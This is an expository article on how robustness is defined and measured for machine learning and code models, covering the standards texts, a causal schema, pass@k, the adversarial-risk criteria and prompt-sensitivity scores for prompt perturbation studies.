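# How robustness is defined for machine learning and code models, and which definition suits prompt perturbation studies

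## What it means to call a model robust

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change. Researchers apply the term to image classifiers in poor lighting, loan models that applicants learn to game, and language models whose users phrase the same request in different ways. A prompt perturbation study tests robustness to phrasing. The experimenter changes the wording or format of a prompt but not the task, and measures the effect on the model's answers. Code models, which read or write programs, suit such studies well because anyone can run a generated program and check its output.

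In an invented example, a user asks a code model for a function that returns the largest number in a list that is strictly smaller than the maximum, or None if there isn't one. The model writes a correct program. Another user asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. Both requests have the same correct answer for every list, but this time the model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. For the list 5, 5, 3, that program returns 5 instead of 3. The first wording is the original prompt, and the second is a perturbation of it, meaning a deliberate change to the input.

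One failure is weak evidence that the model is not robust. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model might fail the original prompt on the next try. The wording "second-largest" may also invite a misreading that "strictly smaller than the maximum" does not, and a hurried human programmer might misread it too. The model might also handle forty other rewordings without trouble. Anyone who calls the model "not robust" needs to say what should have stayed the same, under which changes, and how much failure is too much.

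### Three uses of the word

Software engineering has an older definition. The standard glossary from IEEE (1990), the engineers' professional body, defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component works correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions"; Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) still take it as their starting point in a review of software robustness. IEEE has since superseded the glossary, but the wording survives: SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, credits it to a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard of 2010. On this definition a robust booking system answers an impossible date with an error message, and a fragile one crashes. The definition does not reach the opening example, because both requests there are perfectly valid. (A prompt full of typos is closer to the border.)

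People also call a generated program robust when it handles bad input well. Suppose someone passes the function from the opening example an empty list, or no list at all. A guarded program returns None or raises a clear error, while the program that sorts and picks the last element but one simply crashes. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, measured this property for four small open models from 2024 on 230 Java tasks. They extracted the elementary conditions from each generated program, such as a check that a length exceeds zero, and compared them with the conditions in a human-written solution. With $U_A$ for the set of conditions in the generated program and $U_B$ for the set in the human one, their index is

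$$RRI = \frac{|U_A \cap U_B| + \alpha\,|U_A \setminus U_B|}{|U_B|} - 1, \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

On average, 43.1% of the programs that compiled scored below zero, which the study treats as less robust than the human version, and 14.1% scored above zero. The index is crude because, with $\alpha$ set to 1, the numerator is just the number of conditions in the generated program, so a program with the right number of irrelevant checks ties with the reference. The study reports that over 90% of the deficiencies came from missing conditional checks, but it looked for deficiencies only among programs that scored below zero, which already have fewer conditions. The study's stronger point is that a program can pass every test and still lack checks it needs.

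Neither usage covers the opening example, where the model's own input changed. A model can behave consistently and still write fragile code, for example by omitting the empty-list check however the request is worded. From here on, robustness means only how a model's behavior holds up when its own input changes.

### What the official texts leave open

Of the several standards documents and laws that address robustness, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards organizations, has the broadest definition: an AI system is robust to the extent that it can keep its performance at the same level "under any circumstances". No system meets this definition if it is taken literally, because a note extends "circumstances" to hardware failure, and no model keeps its accuracy when its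 hardware fails. The report's test procedure starts with a statement of robustness goals, in which the tester identifies the targets and picks the metrics. Each tester therefore still has to specify what counts as robust.

Two years later, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2023) kept "any circumstances" but narrowed "performance" to "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. A study that checks only whether the output text stays identical does not measure correctness. The standard's list of circumstances is still very wide, covering unseen, biased and adversarial inputs as well as the invalid inputs that software engineering has long been concerned with. A note adds that machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances.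 The level of correctness that a robust system maintains must therefore be short of perfect, and the standard does not specify how far it may fall.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US federal standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, takes its definition from another ISO/IEC document. That definition refers to "a variety of circumstances" where the texts above have "any". This is easier to satisfy but no easier to test, because it doesn't specify which circumstances to include. NIST includes uses that nobody initially anticipated, which a tester cannot list in advance. It also treats robustness and generalizability as the same, although a model can do well on new examples of a familiar kind and badly on altered ones. The agency is now revising the framework.

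The EU's AI Act is legally binding but is the least specific of these sources. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and are "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it does not define robustness. Its second paragraph leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage others to develop. Its third requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require the same for robustness. A separate paragraph covers inputs that an attacker designs to cause mistakes, under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and a mismatch between the law's terms and those of machine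 learning research.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) comes closest of the official texts to a measurement, but it is still a draft. A planned third part of a series that began in 2021, it repeats the phrase about any circumstances but treats it as a general goal that covers several distinct properties. Before the assessment, testers must describe the domain of use, name the perturbations, and set and justify a threshold. They may also need to decide whether the output must stay unchanged or may change within a limit. The draft uses a separate term, stability, for unchanged output. In one of its examples, which is close to a prompt study, testers swap neighboring characters at random to imitate typos and observe whether the output changes. The draft prescribes no threshold values, which is reasonable because they depend on the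 task and the use.

### A target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance

In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote (2023) had already worked out the general form of such a specification. They start from everyday usage, which treats robustness as a property of a single thing. For example, a coffee machine is robust if it generally works. That usage doesn't state the range of situations, so nobody can test the claim. A usable claim relates a target that should stay stable to a modifier that changes.

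Calling the target robust is a causal claim that it would stay stable if someone intervened on the modifier, whether or not anyone ever does. A prompt study tests a finite number of rewordings, but its conclusion usually extends to untested ones. Logs of real conversations are a poor substitute for an experiment because users who write terse prompts may also bring harder tasks, which could explain a higher failure rate on those prompts. Holding the task fixed while rewriting the prompt rules out that explanation.

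One objection to the causal reading is that a model's input and output may be linked only mathematically, not causally. Freiesleben and Grote reply that experiments use physical implementations of models, and that a causal description still works for a pure function, even if it is more elaborate than necessary.

Two limits complete the analysis. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. If no change to the modifier could ever move the target, then the modifier is not a cause of the target and robustness is trivial, so interesting claims concern a restricted domain. The tolerance is the amount of movement in the target that the user will accept. It should be small for a model that supports clinical decisions and can be much larger for one that filters junk email. In symbols, $T$ is robust to $M$ in the domain $D_M$ with tolerance $\alpha_T$ if and only if

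$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M.$$

The expression $do(M)=m$ comes from the mathematics of causal inference and means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$, as opposed to merely observing that value. The function $d_T$ measures the distance between two values of the target. For the opening example, one way to fill the slots is this:

| Slot | Symbol | Opening example |
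|---|---|---|
| Target | $T$ | The test result of the generated function: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail |
| Modifier | $M$ | The wording of the request |
| Domain | $D_M$ | All rewordings that leave the right answer for every list unchanged |
| Tolerance | $\alpha_T$ | 0, so no rewording may change the result |

With the absolute difference as the distance, the two wordings give $|1 - 0| = 1$, which exceeds the tolerance of 0, so the model is not robust. The same model can count as robust under a different target, tolerance or domain. For example, if the target is the probability of a pass over many attempts, with 0.8 for the original prompt and 0.7 for the rewording, the distance of 0.1 is within a tolerance of 0.15. If the domain is instead restricted to typos, the rewording falls outside the claim, and the model may well count as robust.

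A model that fails the task under every wording satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this result by making competence under ordinary conditions a prerequisite for robustness, but they state the prerequisite only in prose and not in the inequality. The formula also measures distance, which counts changes in both directions, so a rewording that raises the pass probability from 0.5 to 0.9 violates it as much as one that lowers the probability by the same amount. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt the analysis to changes in a model's input and make it one-sided, so that only a fall in predictive performance below the permitted level counts against the model. The one-sided version is probably right for a buyer who wants a reliable tool, but a scientist who wants to know whether wording influences the model at all should prefer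 the distance.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is one concept rather than a family of unrelated ones, because the same schema covers natural shifts in data, deliberate attacks and the stability of a model's explanations. That seems right, but almost any claim that something stays roughly the same fits the schema, so it cannot show that one way of filling it in is better than another. It is useful as a checklist, because a robustness claim that leaves part of the schema blank cannot yet be tested.

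The modifier can be the workspace instead of the prompt, for instance. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual request and hidden tests but started five coding agents (language models that read files, run commands and edit code) in a workspace containing another agent's flawed work. Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made changes while the agents were working, and GPT-6 Astra's success fell from 67.35% to 24.79%. However, some of these changes revised the requirements as well as the workspace, so the correct outcome also changed.

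### Unit tests, pass@1 and pass@k

For code models the target is usually a test result. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For the opening task, a tester might write three tests: `[1, 2]` should give `1`, `[5, 5, 3]` should give `3`, and `[4]` should give `None`. The faulty program passes the first, fails the second and crashes on the third. Benchmarks normally count a program as correct only if it passes all the tests. In SWE-Residual, the median flawed workspace on DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests but still counted as a failure.

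Weak tests can make a model look more robust than it is. If the tester had written only the first test, the faulty program would have passed, both wordings would have scored 1, and the study would have found no effect of wording.

Because a model can write a different program on each attempt, researchers report success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes the task's tests. Pass@1 is the case of a single program. Li, He and colleagues, for example, had each model write one program per task by always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), which removes the deliberate randomness, and their pass@1 scores of 34% to 49% are simply the shares of tasks solved. If a model answers at random and each program passes independently with probability $p$, then

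$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A researcher does not know $p$ and has to estimate. Suppose the model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass. Among all the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ programs, the share with no passing program is $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so the estimate of pass@k is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For $k=1$ this is $c/n$. For larger $k$ it is better than putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the earlier formula, because that gives values that are too low on average.

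The choice of $k$ affects how large a wording effect looks. If a rewording cuts $p$ from 0.6 to 0.3, pass@1 falls by 30 percentage points, but pass@10 falls only from about 100% to 97%, because ten attempts nearly always include a success either way. On a very hard task, pass@10 falls more than pass@1. A cut in $p$ from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers pass@1 by one percentage point and pass@10 from about 18% to 10%. A drop in pass@10 is therefore not comparable with a drop in pass@1, even for the same model and the same prompts. Pass@1 fits a user who takes the first answer, while a larger $k$ fits a workflow that generates several programs, tests them all and keeps one that works.

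### Four choices behind a measurement

To turn the general idea into a number, the designer of a prompt perturbation study has to make four choices.

1. Comparison. The researcher can compare the answer to a changed prompt with the model's answer to the original prompt, or with an outside standard such as the task's tests. A model that writes the same wrong program under both wordings does perfectly on one comparison and fails the other. In the formula, this choice fixes the target $T$ and the distance $d_T$, and it gives the tolerance its meaning.

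2. Allowed changes. The domain $D_M$ becomes a perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of a prompt that the definition allows: typos, paraphrases, renamed variables and so on. Most studies want meaning-preserving changes, which leave the set of correct answers as it was, and the opening example shows how quickly people can disagree about whether a given change qualifies.

3. Combination. Freiesleben and Grote's "for all" makes the most damaging change decisive, which is a worst-case definition; an average-case definition takes the expected result over the changes instead. Suppose a model passes with probability 0.8 on the original prompt and with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 on four rewordings. With a tolerance of 0.15 the model is robust on average, since the mean is 0.7, and far from robust in the worst case.

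4. Treatment of chance. The target in the formula is a random variable, and the inequality does not determine whether to compare single answers, averages or whole distributions. Single answers can mislead badly. If a model passes with probability one half under each of two wordings, and the attempts are independent, then half of all one-shot comparisons will show a pass on one side and a fail on the other, although the wording makes no difference to the model's chances.

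## What the answer to a changed prompt is compared with

After changing an input, a researcher can compare the model's new answer with its earlier answer, with the correct answer to the original input, or with the correct answer to the changed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. In their notation, $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed input, $h$ the model and $c$ the truth, so $h(x')$ is the model's new answer and $c(x')$ is the correct answer to the changed input.

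| Criterion | The new answer fails if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ | It differs from the model's earlier answer |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ | It differs from the correct answer to the original input |
| Error region | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ | It is wrong for the changed input |

In the "corrupted instance" setting, the model receives a damaged copy of an input and should still give the answer for the undamaged input. The "error region" is the set of inputs on which the model is wrong.

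Each criterion gives a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has a failure nearby. With $D$ for the distribution of inputs and $B_r(x)$ for all inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, including $x$ itself, the three risks are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Risk}^{PC}_r(h) &= \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x):\ h(x') \neq h(x)\big],\\
\text{Risk}^{CI}_r(h,c) &= \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x):\ h(x') \neq c(x)\big],\\
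\text{Risk}^{ER}_r(h,c) &= \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x):\ h(x') \neq c(x')\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

One bad $x'$ is enough, so these are worst-case measures, but the same three comparisons work equally well inside an average.

The risks coincide under two assumptions. The first, truth proximity, is that small changes to the input don't change the correct answer, so $c(x') = c(x)$. This makes the corrupted-instance and error-region criteria identical. The second, initial correctness, is that the model was right on the original input. Then $h(x) = c(x)$, and the prediction-change criterion is the same as the corrupted-instance one. Both assumptions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph of a cat with a few imperceptibly altered pixels. That may be why researchers often leave the definition implicit, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) observe in *Statistically Robust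 Neural Network Classification*.

### A rule that looks stable because it never answers yes

Diochnos and colleagues used a simple kind of rule, the monotone conjunction, to study what happens when the assumptions fail. The input is a string of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if every bit in a chosen set is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the set contains only the first bit and the model has learned the rule perfectly. Flipping the first bit of any input changes both the correct answer and the model's answer, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are both 1 at a distance of one flip. The error-region risk is zero because the model is still correct on the changed input.

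A poorly learned rule can produce the opposite distortion. In one experiment the inputs had 100 random bits, and the learning algorithm started from a rule that required all 100 to be 1. It dropped the requirement for a bit only when a training example with the answer 1 had a 0 there. If the true rule requires only 20 particular bits to be 1, about one input in a million has the answer 1, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never contains one. The learned rule then still requires all 100 bits and practically always gives the answer 0, which is almost always right because the correct answer is nearly always 0 too.

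A typical input has about 50 zeros, and someone would have to flip all of them to make this model answer 1. The average distance to the nearest failure is therefore about 50 flips under prediction change and corrupted instance. Under error region, flipping the ten or so zeros among the 20 bits that matter is enough. The correct answer then becomes 1, so the model is wrong to keep answering 0. The measured averages over 500 runs followed this pattern, and the same model looked about five times as robust under the first two criteria as under the third.

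The setting is artificial, and the gap depends on the learner. The three measures were much closer with a second algorithm, which keeps its rules short. Still, the experiment shows that an unchanged answer can be wrong and a changed answer can be right. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error region as the default. Wang and colleagues object that it usually can't be measured, because changed inputs don't come with correct answers, and they use the corrupted-instance criterion instead. These positions are compatible, because the error region better describes what most people want from a model, and the corrupted-instance criterion estimates it well when the changes preserve the correct answer.

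### Invariance and equivariance

For prompts, $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the changed one. Prediction change then tests invariance, which means that the model's output stays the same, whether or not it is correct. This test needs no answer key, so a company can run it on its users' real requests, for which nobody has written tests. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score.

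The other two criteria need a small adjustment for code, because a programming task has many correct solutions. The single correct answer $c(x)$ becomes a set $C(x)$ of correct programs. The new answer fails under the corrupted-instance criterion if it lies outside $C(x)$, and under the error-region criterion if it lies outside $C(x')$. One of the equivalences above then no longer holds, because a model can switch from one correct program to another, which violates invariance even though the new program is also correct.

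If the change preserves the meaning, then $C(x') = C(x)$ and the tests for the original task are valid for both prompts, so most prompt perturbation studies can reuse a benchmark's tests. Whether a given paraphrase preserves the meaning is a separate problem. If the change alters the meaning, the old tests give misleading results. In the opening example, suppose the user asks for the smallest number strictly larger than the minimum, instead of the largest number strictly smaller than the maximum. For the list 5, 5, 3, the correct answer is now 5 rather than 3. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria, a model that overlooks the edit and writes the old program again passes, while a model that reads the request properly fails. Only the error-region criterion, with new tests for the new request, correctly fails the first model and passes the second.

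HELM, a broad benchmark of language models by Liang and colleagues (2023), has tests for both situations. Its invariance tests add typos, misspellings and other harmless changes to the prompts and, according to *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), score the new answers by exact match. This is a corrupted-instance comparison, despite the tests' name, because the score depends on the reference answer and not on the model's original answer. HELM's equivariance tests use pairs of inputs in which a small edit changes the correct answer, such as rewording a film review from favorable to unfavorable. Equivariance means that the output changes in step with the correct answer. A model that has learned to ignore small differences in wording will do well on the typos and badly on the edited reviews, so a study that uses only invariance tests could wrongly count it as robust.

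### Same text, same behavior, same verdict

The comparison also depends on what counts as the same output. An image classifier returns a label, and two labels are either equal or not. Programs can be compared by their text, by their behavior on every input, or by their test verdicts, and each of these standards ignores some differences that the previous one counts.

An early study of code models avoided the problem because its models produced only short labels. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested three neural networks that read a Java method and predict its name. They rewrote the methods without changing what the code computes, for example by turning a for loop into a while loop, and counted how often the predicted name changed. In one case, renaming a variable from `other` to `var0` changed the prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`.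 Between 26% and 73% of predictions changed, depending on the network, the training data and the type of rewrite. They called the property generalizability because they felt "robustness" implied attacks and imperceptible changes, and a rewritten program is visibly different.

They also recorded whether each prediction was correct before and after the rewrite, which makes the headline figure much easier to interpret. For one network, trained on the largest dataset, renaming a variable changed 31.9% of the predictions:

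| Effect of renaming a variable | Share of rewritten methods |
|---|---|
| Correct before and after | 14.6% |
| Correct, then wrong | 0.8% |
| Wrong, then correct | 1.1% |
| Same wrong name | 53.5% |
| One wrong name, then another | 30.0% |

Nearly all the changes were from one wrong name to another. The network was clearly sensitive to variable names, but the share of correct names barely changed, rising from 15.3% to 15.7%. For all three networks, wrong predictions changed more often than correct ones, so a weak model tends to have a high prediction-change percentage partly because more of its predictions are wrong.

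Rabin and colleagues also found no clear relation between this percentage and changes in the F1 score, which gives partial credit for a name that shares words with the correct one. That finding is less secure because their "before" scores include each test method once, while their "after" scores include a method once for every place where it could be rewritten. The two sets of scores therefore describe different mixtures of methods.

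Three years later, code models were writing whole functions, and researchers could run the output. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) had GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, write 892 Java methods from one-sentence descriptions. They then paraphrased each description by hand and requested the method again. Copilot produced different code for 408 methods, or 46%. Tests passed for 112 methods with the original descriptions and 122 with the paraphrases. Only 98 methods passed both times, so 14 passed only with the original description and 24 only with the paraphrase.

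The results of that experiment can be reported in several very different ways. The text changed in 46% of cases. The verdict changed for 38 methods, which is 4% of all 892, or 28% of the 136 that passed at least once (the abstract gives the 28%). The pass rate rose by one percentage point. All these figures are correct, but the 46% is a poor measure of whether paraphrasing harms a user. Copilot also ran only once per description, so some of the differences might have appeared even with identical descriptions.

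Examples from Mastropaolo and colleagues show why the levels diverge. In one, the developers' code checked that a list contained an element before removing it. Copilot's version left out the check but behaved the same, because Java's own removal method performs it anyway. In another, the developers' code shifted two-dimensional coordinates, while Copilot's also shifted three-dimensional ones. Those two programs are 165 edits apart and behave differently, but both pass the tests. These examples compare Copilot's code with human code, but two programs from the same model can differ in the same ways.

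Behavior is probably the most informative level to compare, and also the hardest to measure, because no finite set of tests covers every input. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring it in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, a study of automatic translation from C to Rust. They altered the C code in ways that preserved its behavior and checked whether the system could still translate it. A translation succeeded if it compiled and if differential fuzzing, which runs two programs on a stream of generated inputs and compares their outputs, found no disagreement with the C code within a time limit. This is a corrupted-instance comparison because each translation is checked against the C program, which defines the correct behavior, rather than against the model's earlier translation. A researcher without such a reference could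 instead fuzz two generated programs against each other, which would test invariance of behavior.

An example in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows all three levels. A small open code model had to order a list of tasks, given each task's start time and duration. With the original prompt, it wrote a short program around a priority queue. After the researchers introduced irregular capitalization into the description, it wrote a longer simulation that tracks the current time. The two programs have little text in common, and they also behave differently. As printed, the first ignores the start times, and the second never removes a finished task from its list, so its loop doesn't end. Both would presumably fail a reasonable set of tests, so a study that records only verdicts would find no effect of the capitalization.

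### Counting changed verdicts

Most studies of code models do record verdicts, and many report only how much the pass rate falls. An invented example shows what this leaves out. A model attempts 100 tasks, once with the original prompt and once with a rewording:

| | Passes with rewording | Fails with rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with original | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Fails with original | 5 | 35 | 40 |
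| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Accuracy falls 5 points, from 60% to 55%. The flip rate, the share of tasks whose verdict differs between the two prompts, is 15%. The drop in accuracy is smaller because the 5 gains cancel half of the 10 losses. The same drop could come from as few as 5 changed verdicts or as many as 85. With 85, the model would lose 45 of the 60 tasks it had solved and gain all 40 it had failed.

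Which number matters depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two prompt templates for a large batch of similar tasks cares about the drop, because gains on some tasks make up for losses on others. Gains on other tasks don't help a programmer who needs one particular function, so the flip rate is closer to that programmer's experience. But the flip rate treats gains and losses alike, so it is best to report the 10 and the 5 separately. ReCode's Robust Relative score, a worst-case measure for code models, also counts changes in both directions. Chance and scoring errors produce flips too, so the 15% is not yet an estimate of the effect of wording.

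Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, extended this idea to more than two prompts. Their starting point was that a model can have the same score on a dataset under every template while succeeding on different tasks each time. For each task they compare every pair of prompts. With $Y(p)$ for the result under prompt $p$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and $n$ prompts, the score for a task is

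$$S = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |Y(p_j) - Y(p_k)|}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

and PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all tasks. With two prompts it equals the flip rate. With more, it is the flip rate to expect from a randomly chosen pair. Unlike a comparison with an original prompt, it treats all wordings alike, which makes sense when no wording has a special status.

Zhuo and colleagues used 12 prompts per task and four datasets, including HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They generally regard a model with a score below 0.1 as highly robust. If 6 of the 12 prompts succeed, 36 of the 66 pairs have differing outcomes and $S$ is 0.55, the highest possible value. If 11 succeed, $S$ is 0.17. If none succeed, $S$ is 0, so a task that the model fails with every prompt counts as perfectly stable.

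They also report that on HumanEval and two other comparatively easy datasets, models with higher accuracy had lower sensitivity, and the relation was roughly linear. This is partly a result of how the score is calculated. If a share $q$ of all answers is correct, PromptSensiScore cannot exceed $2q(1-q)\,n/(n-1)$. At 95% accuracy with 12 prompts, the ceiling is 0.104, so almost any model that accurate meets the threshold of 0.1. A model with 5% accuracy has the same ceiling. Comparing scores is therefore fair only between models of similar accuracy.

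### Definitions that ask for correctness and consistency at once

Some definitions combine the criteria. Liu and colleagues describe robustness in code generation as the ability to preserve "correct and consistent behavior" when inputs have the same meaning but a different surface form. Correctness and consistency give different results for 40 of the 100 tasks above. Of these, 35 fail both times, so their verdict is consistent but they are never correct. The other 5 go from fail to pass, so they end up correct but their verdict is not consistent.

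If the definition requires both properties, only the 50 tasks that pass under both wordings count, and the model is robust on 50% of tasks. For meaning-preserving changes, this is the corrupted-instance criterion with the original prompt included among the allowed prompts. If "preserve" implies that the model must have been correct originally, the figure is 50 of the 60 tasks it first passed, or 83%. If consistent verdicts are enough, the figure is 85%. A definition in words allows all three readings. The first and strictest reading also mixes ability with stability, because a model can improve its score by solving harder tasks without becoming less sensitive to wording.

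### Scores that need no answer key

The flip rate and PromptSensiScore are computed from the model's results, so they need an answer key or a judge. Other measures use only the outputs. Their designers argue, as Chatterjee and colleagues do, that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer to every wording.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two such scores for classification tasks. They reword a prompt many times (30 in their experiments) and average the model's predicted probabilities for each class. With $\bar p(y \mid x)$ for the average probability of class $y$ and $K$ for the number of classes, the sensitivity for an input $x$ is the normalized entropy

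$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{y} \bar p(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar p(y \mid x).$$

Sensitivity is 0 if the model chooses the same class under every wording and 1 if its choices spread evenly over all classes. With two classes and a split of 27 to 3, it is 0.47. The formula does not use the correct labels. Llama 3 70B was less sensitive to wording on a set of scientific texts than on a set of questions (0.04 against 0.13), but its F1 score was also lower on the texts (0.63 against 0.85).

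The formula counts randomness in a model's answers as sensitivity to wording. A model that picks each of two classes with probability one half under every wording has a sensitivity of 1, although the wording has no effect on its answers. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by making the model choose its most probable output.

Their second score, consistency, is easy to misread. It doesn't compare answers to the same input under different wordings. It takes two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that belong to the same true class and measures how similar their averaged predictions are:

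$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\bar p(y \mid x_1) - \bar p(y \mid x_2)\big|.$$

High sensitivity with high consistency suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes across a whole class, and that a better prompt may help. Low consistency suggests that the problem is in the model. Consistency uses correct labels only to group the inputs, so a model can be wrong and still score well on both measures. For example, a model that labels every question about a person as a question about a place, however the prompt is worded, gets all of those questions wrong but has the ideal sensitivity of 0 and the ideal consistency of 1 on them.

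Neither score works directly for programs, which don't fall into a fixed list of classes. Chatterjee and colleagues designed their index, POSIX, for open-ended output. The model answers each of $N$ prompts with the same intent, and the index measures how much the probability of each answer changes when another prompt replaces its own. With $y_j$ for the answer to prompt $x_j$ and $L_j$ for its length in tokens, the value for one set of prompts is

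$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\big|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j},$$

and POSIX is the average over a dataset. The designers wanted the index to rise when a model gives more distinct answers, spreads them more evenly, makes them less similar in meaning, or varies in its confidence. The last condition means that the index can be positive even if every answer is identical. If a model gives the same ten-token answer to two prompts, with probability 0.02 under one and 0.01 under the other, $\psi$ is about 0.07.

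Counting such shifts is reasonable for a model that samples its answers at random, because the user may receive a different answer next time. For code, however, dividing by length is a problem. If the probability of one token in a 200-token program falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the change adds only about 0.01 to that answer's term, although that token may determine whether the program works. The index also requires the model's probabilities, which not every commercial provider supplies.

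Measures from 2026 draw more on the model's internals. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines sensitivity as the difference in the log probability of a single next token, usually the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, between two prompts with the same meaning. The paper derives an approximate upper bound on this difference by multiplying how steeply the log probability changes with the network's internal representation of the prompt by the distance between the two prompts' representations. In one small Llama model, that distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the network separated equivalent prompts instead of grouping them. The bound correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, but the actual change can be small even when the bound is high. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so the result may not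 hold for current frontier models.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) break the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs" in a question about animals. They compare these contributions under two equivalent templates and call a contribution unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. In their case studies, 60–80% of the important contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Whether this counts as a lack of robustness depends on what is meant to stay stable. An unstable contribution is not itself a wrong answer, so nothing has failed for a user who gets the same correct answer twice. For a developer, the instability could still be an early warning, because it was worse in the cases where the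 answer changed.

Aggregation can also hide changes within a single long answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, note that a summary can remain similar overall while one name, relation or conclusion changes. Their training method splits the answers to the original and changed prompts into segments, matches the segments and penalizes those whose meaning differs most. They worked on summaries, but the concern applies at least as strongly to code. If rewording the prompt changes `<` to `<=` in a fifty-line program, the two versions will score as nearly identical on almost any measure of text similarity, but the new one may fail when the compared values are equal.

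## Which changes to a prompt leave the task the same

Researchers who work with images can almost guarantee that a change preserves the task by keeping the change small. A small change to a prompt does not give the same assurance, so researchers who study code models have to choose their perturbation set in some other way and check that the changed prompts still describe the same task.

### Why small changes are safe only in images

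An image is a grid of numbers that record brightness. A common perturbation set for an image $x$ contains every image in which no number differs from the original by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The infinity norm $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in brightness at any single pixel between the two images. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 2, no change within the limit alters what a photograph shows. Setting $\epsilon$ therefore defines an enormous set of images without anyone having to inspect them one by one. This works only while $\epsilon$ is small, because at 128 the set includes a plain gray rectangle.

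Text has distances too, such as the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, but they are a poor guide to whether two prompts set the same task. Replacing the 2 with a 3 in "Return the 2 largest numbers in the list" is a single edit, but it makes every correct program wrong for any list of three or more numbers. By contrast, the requests "Remove the duplicates from this list, keeping the first copy of each item" and "Go through the items from left to right and copy an item to the output only if it isn't there yet" describe the same function, though they have hardly a phrase in common. A distance limit high enough to allow that rewording would also allow changing the request into one to sort or reverse the list.

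Code has the same problem. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, reverse a condition by changing one character, from `a > b` to `a < b`. By contrast, mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms that return the same sorted list.

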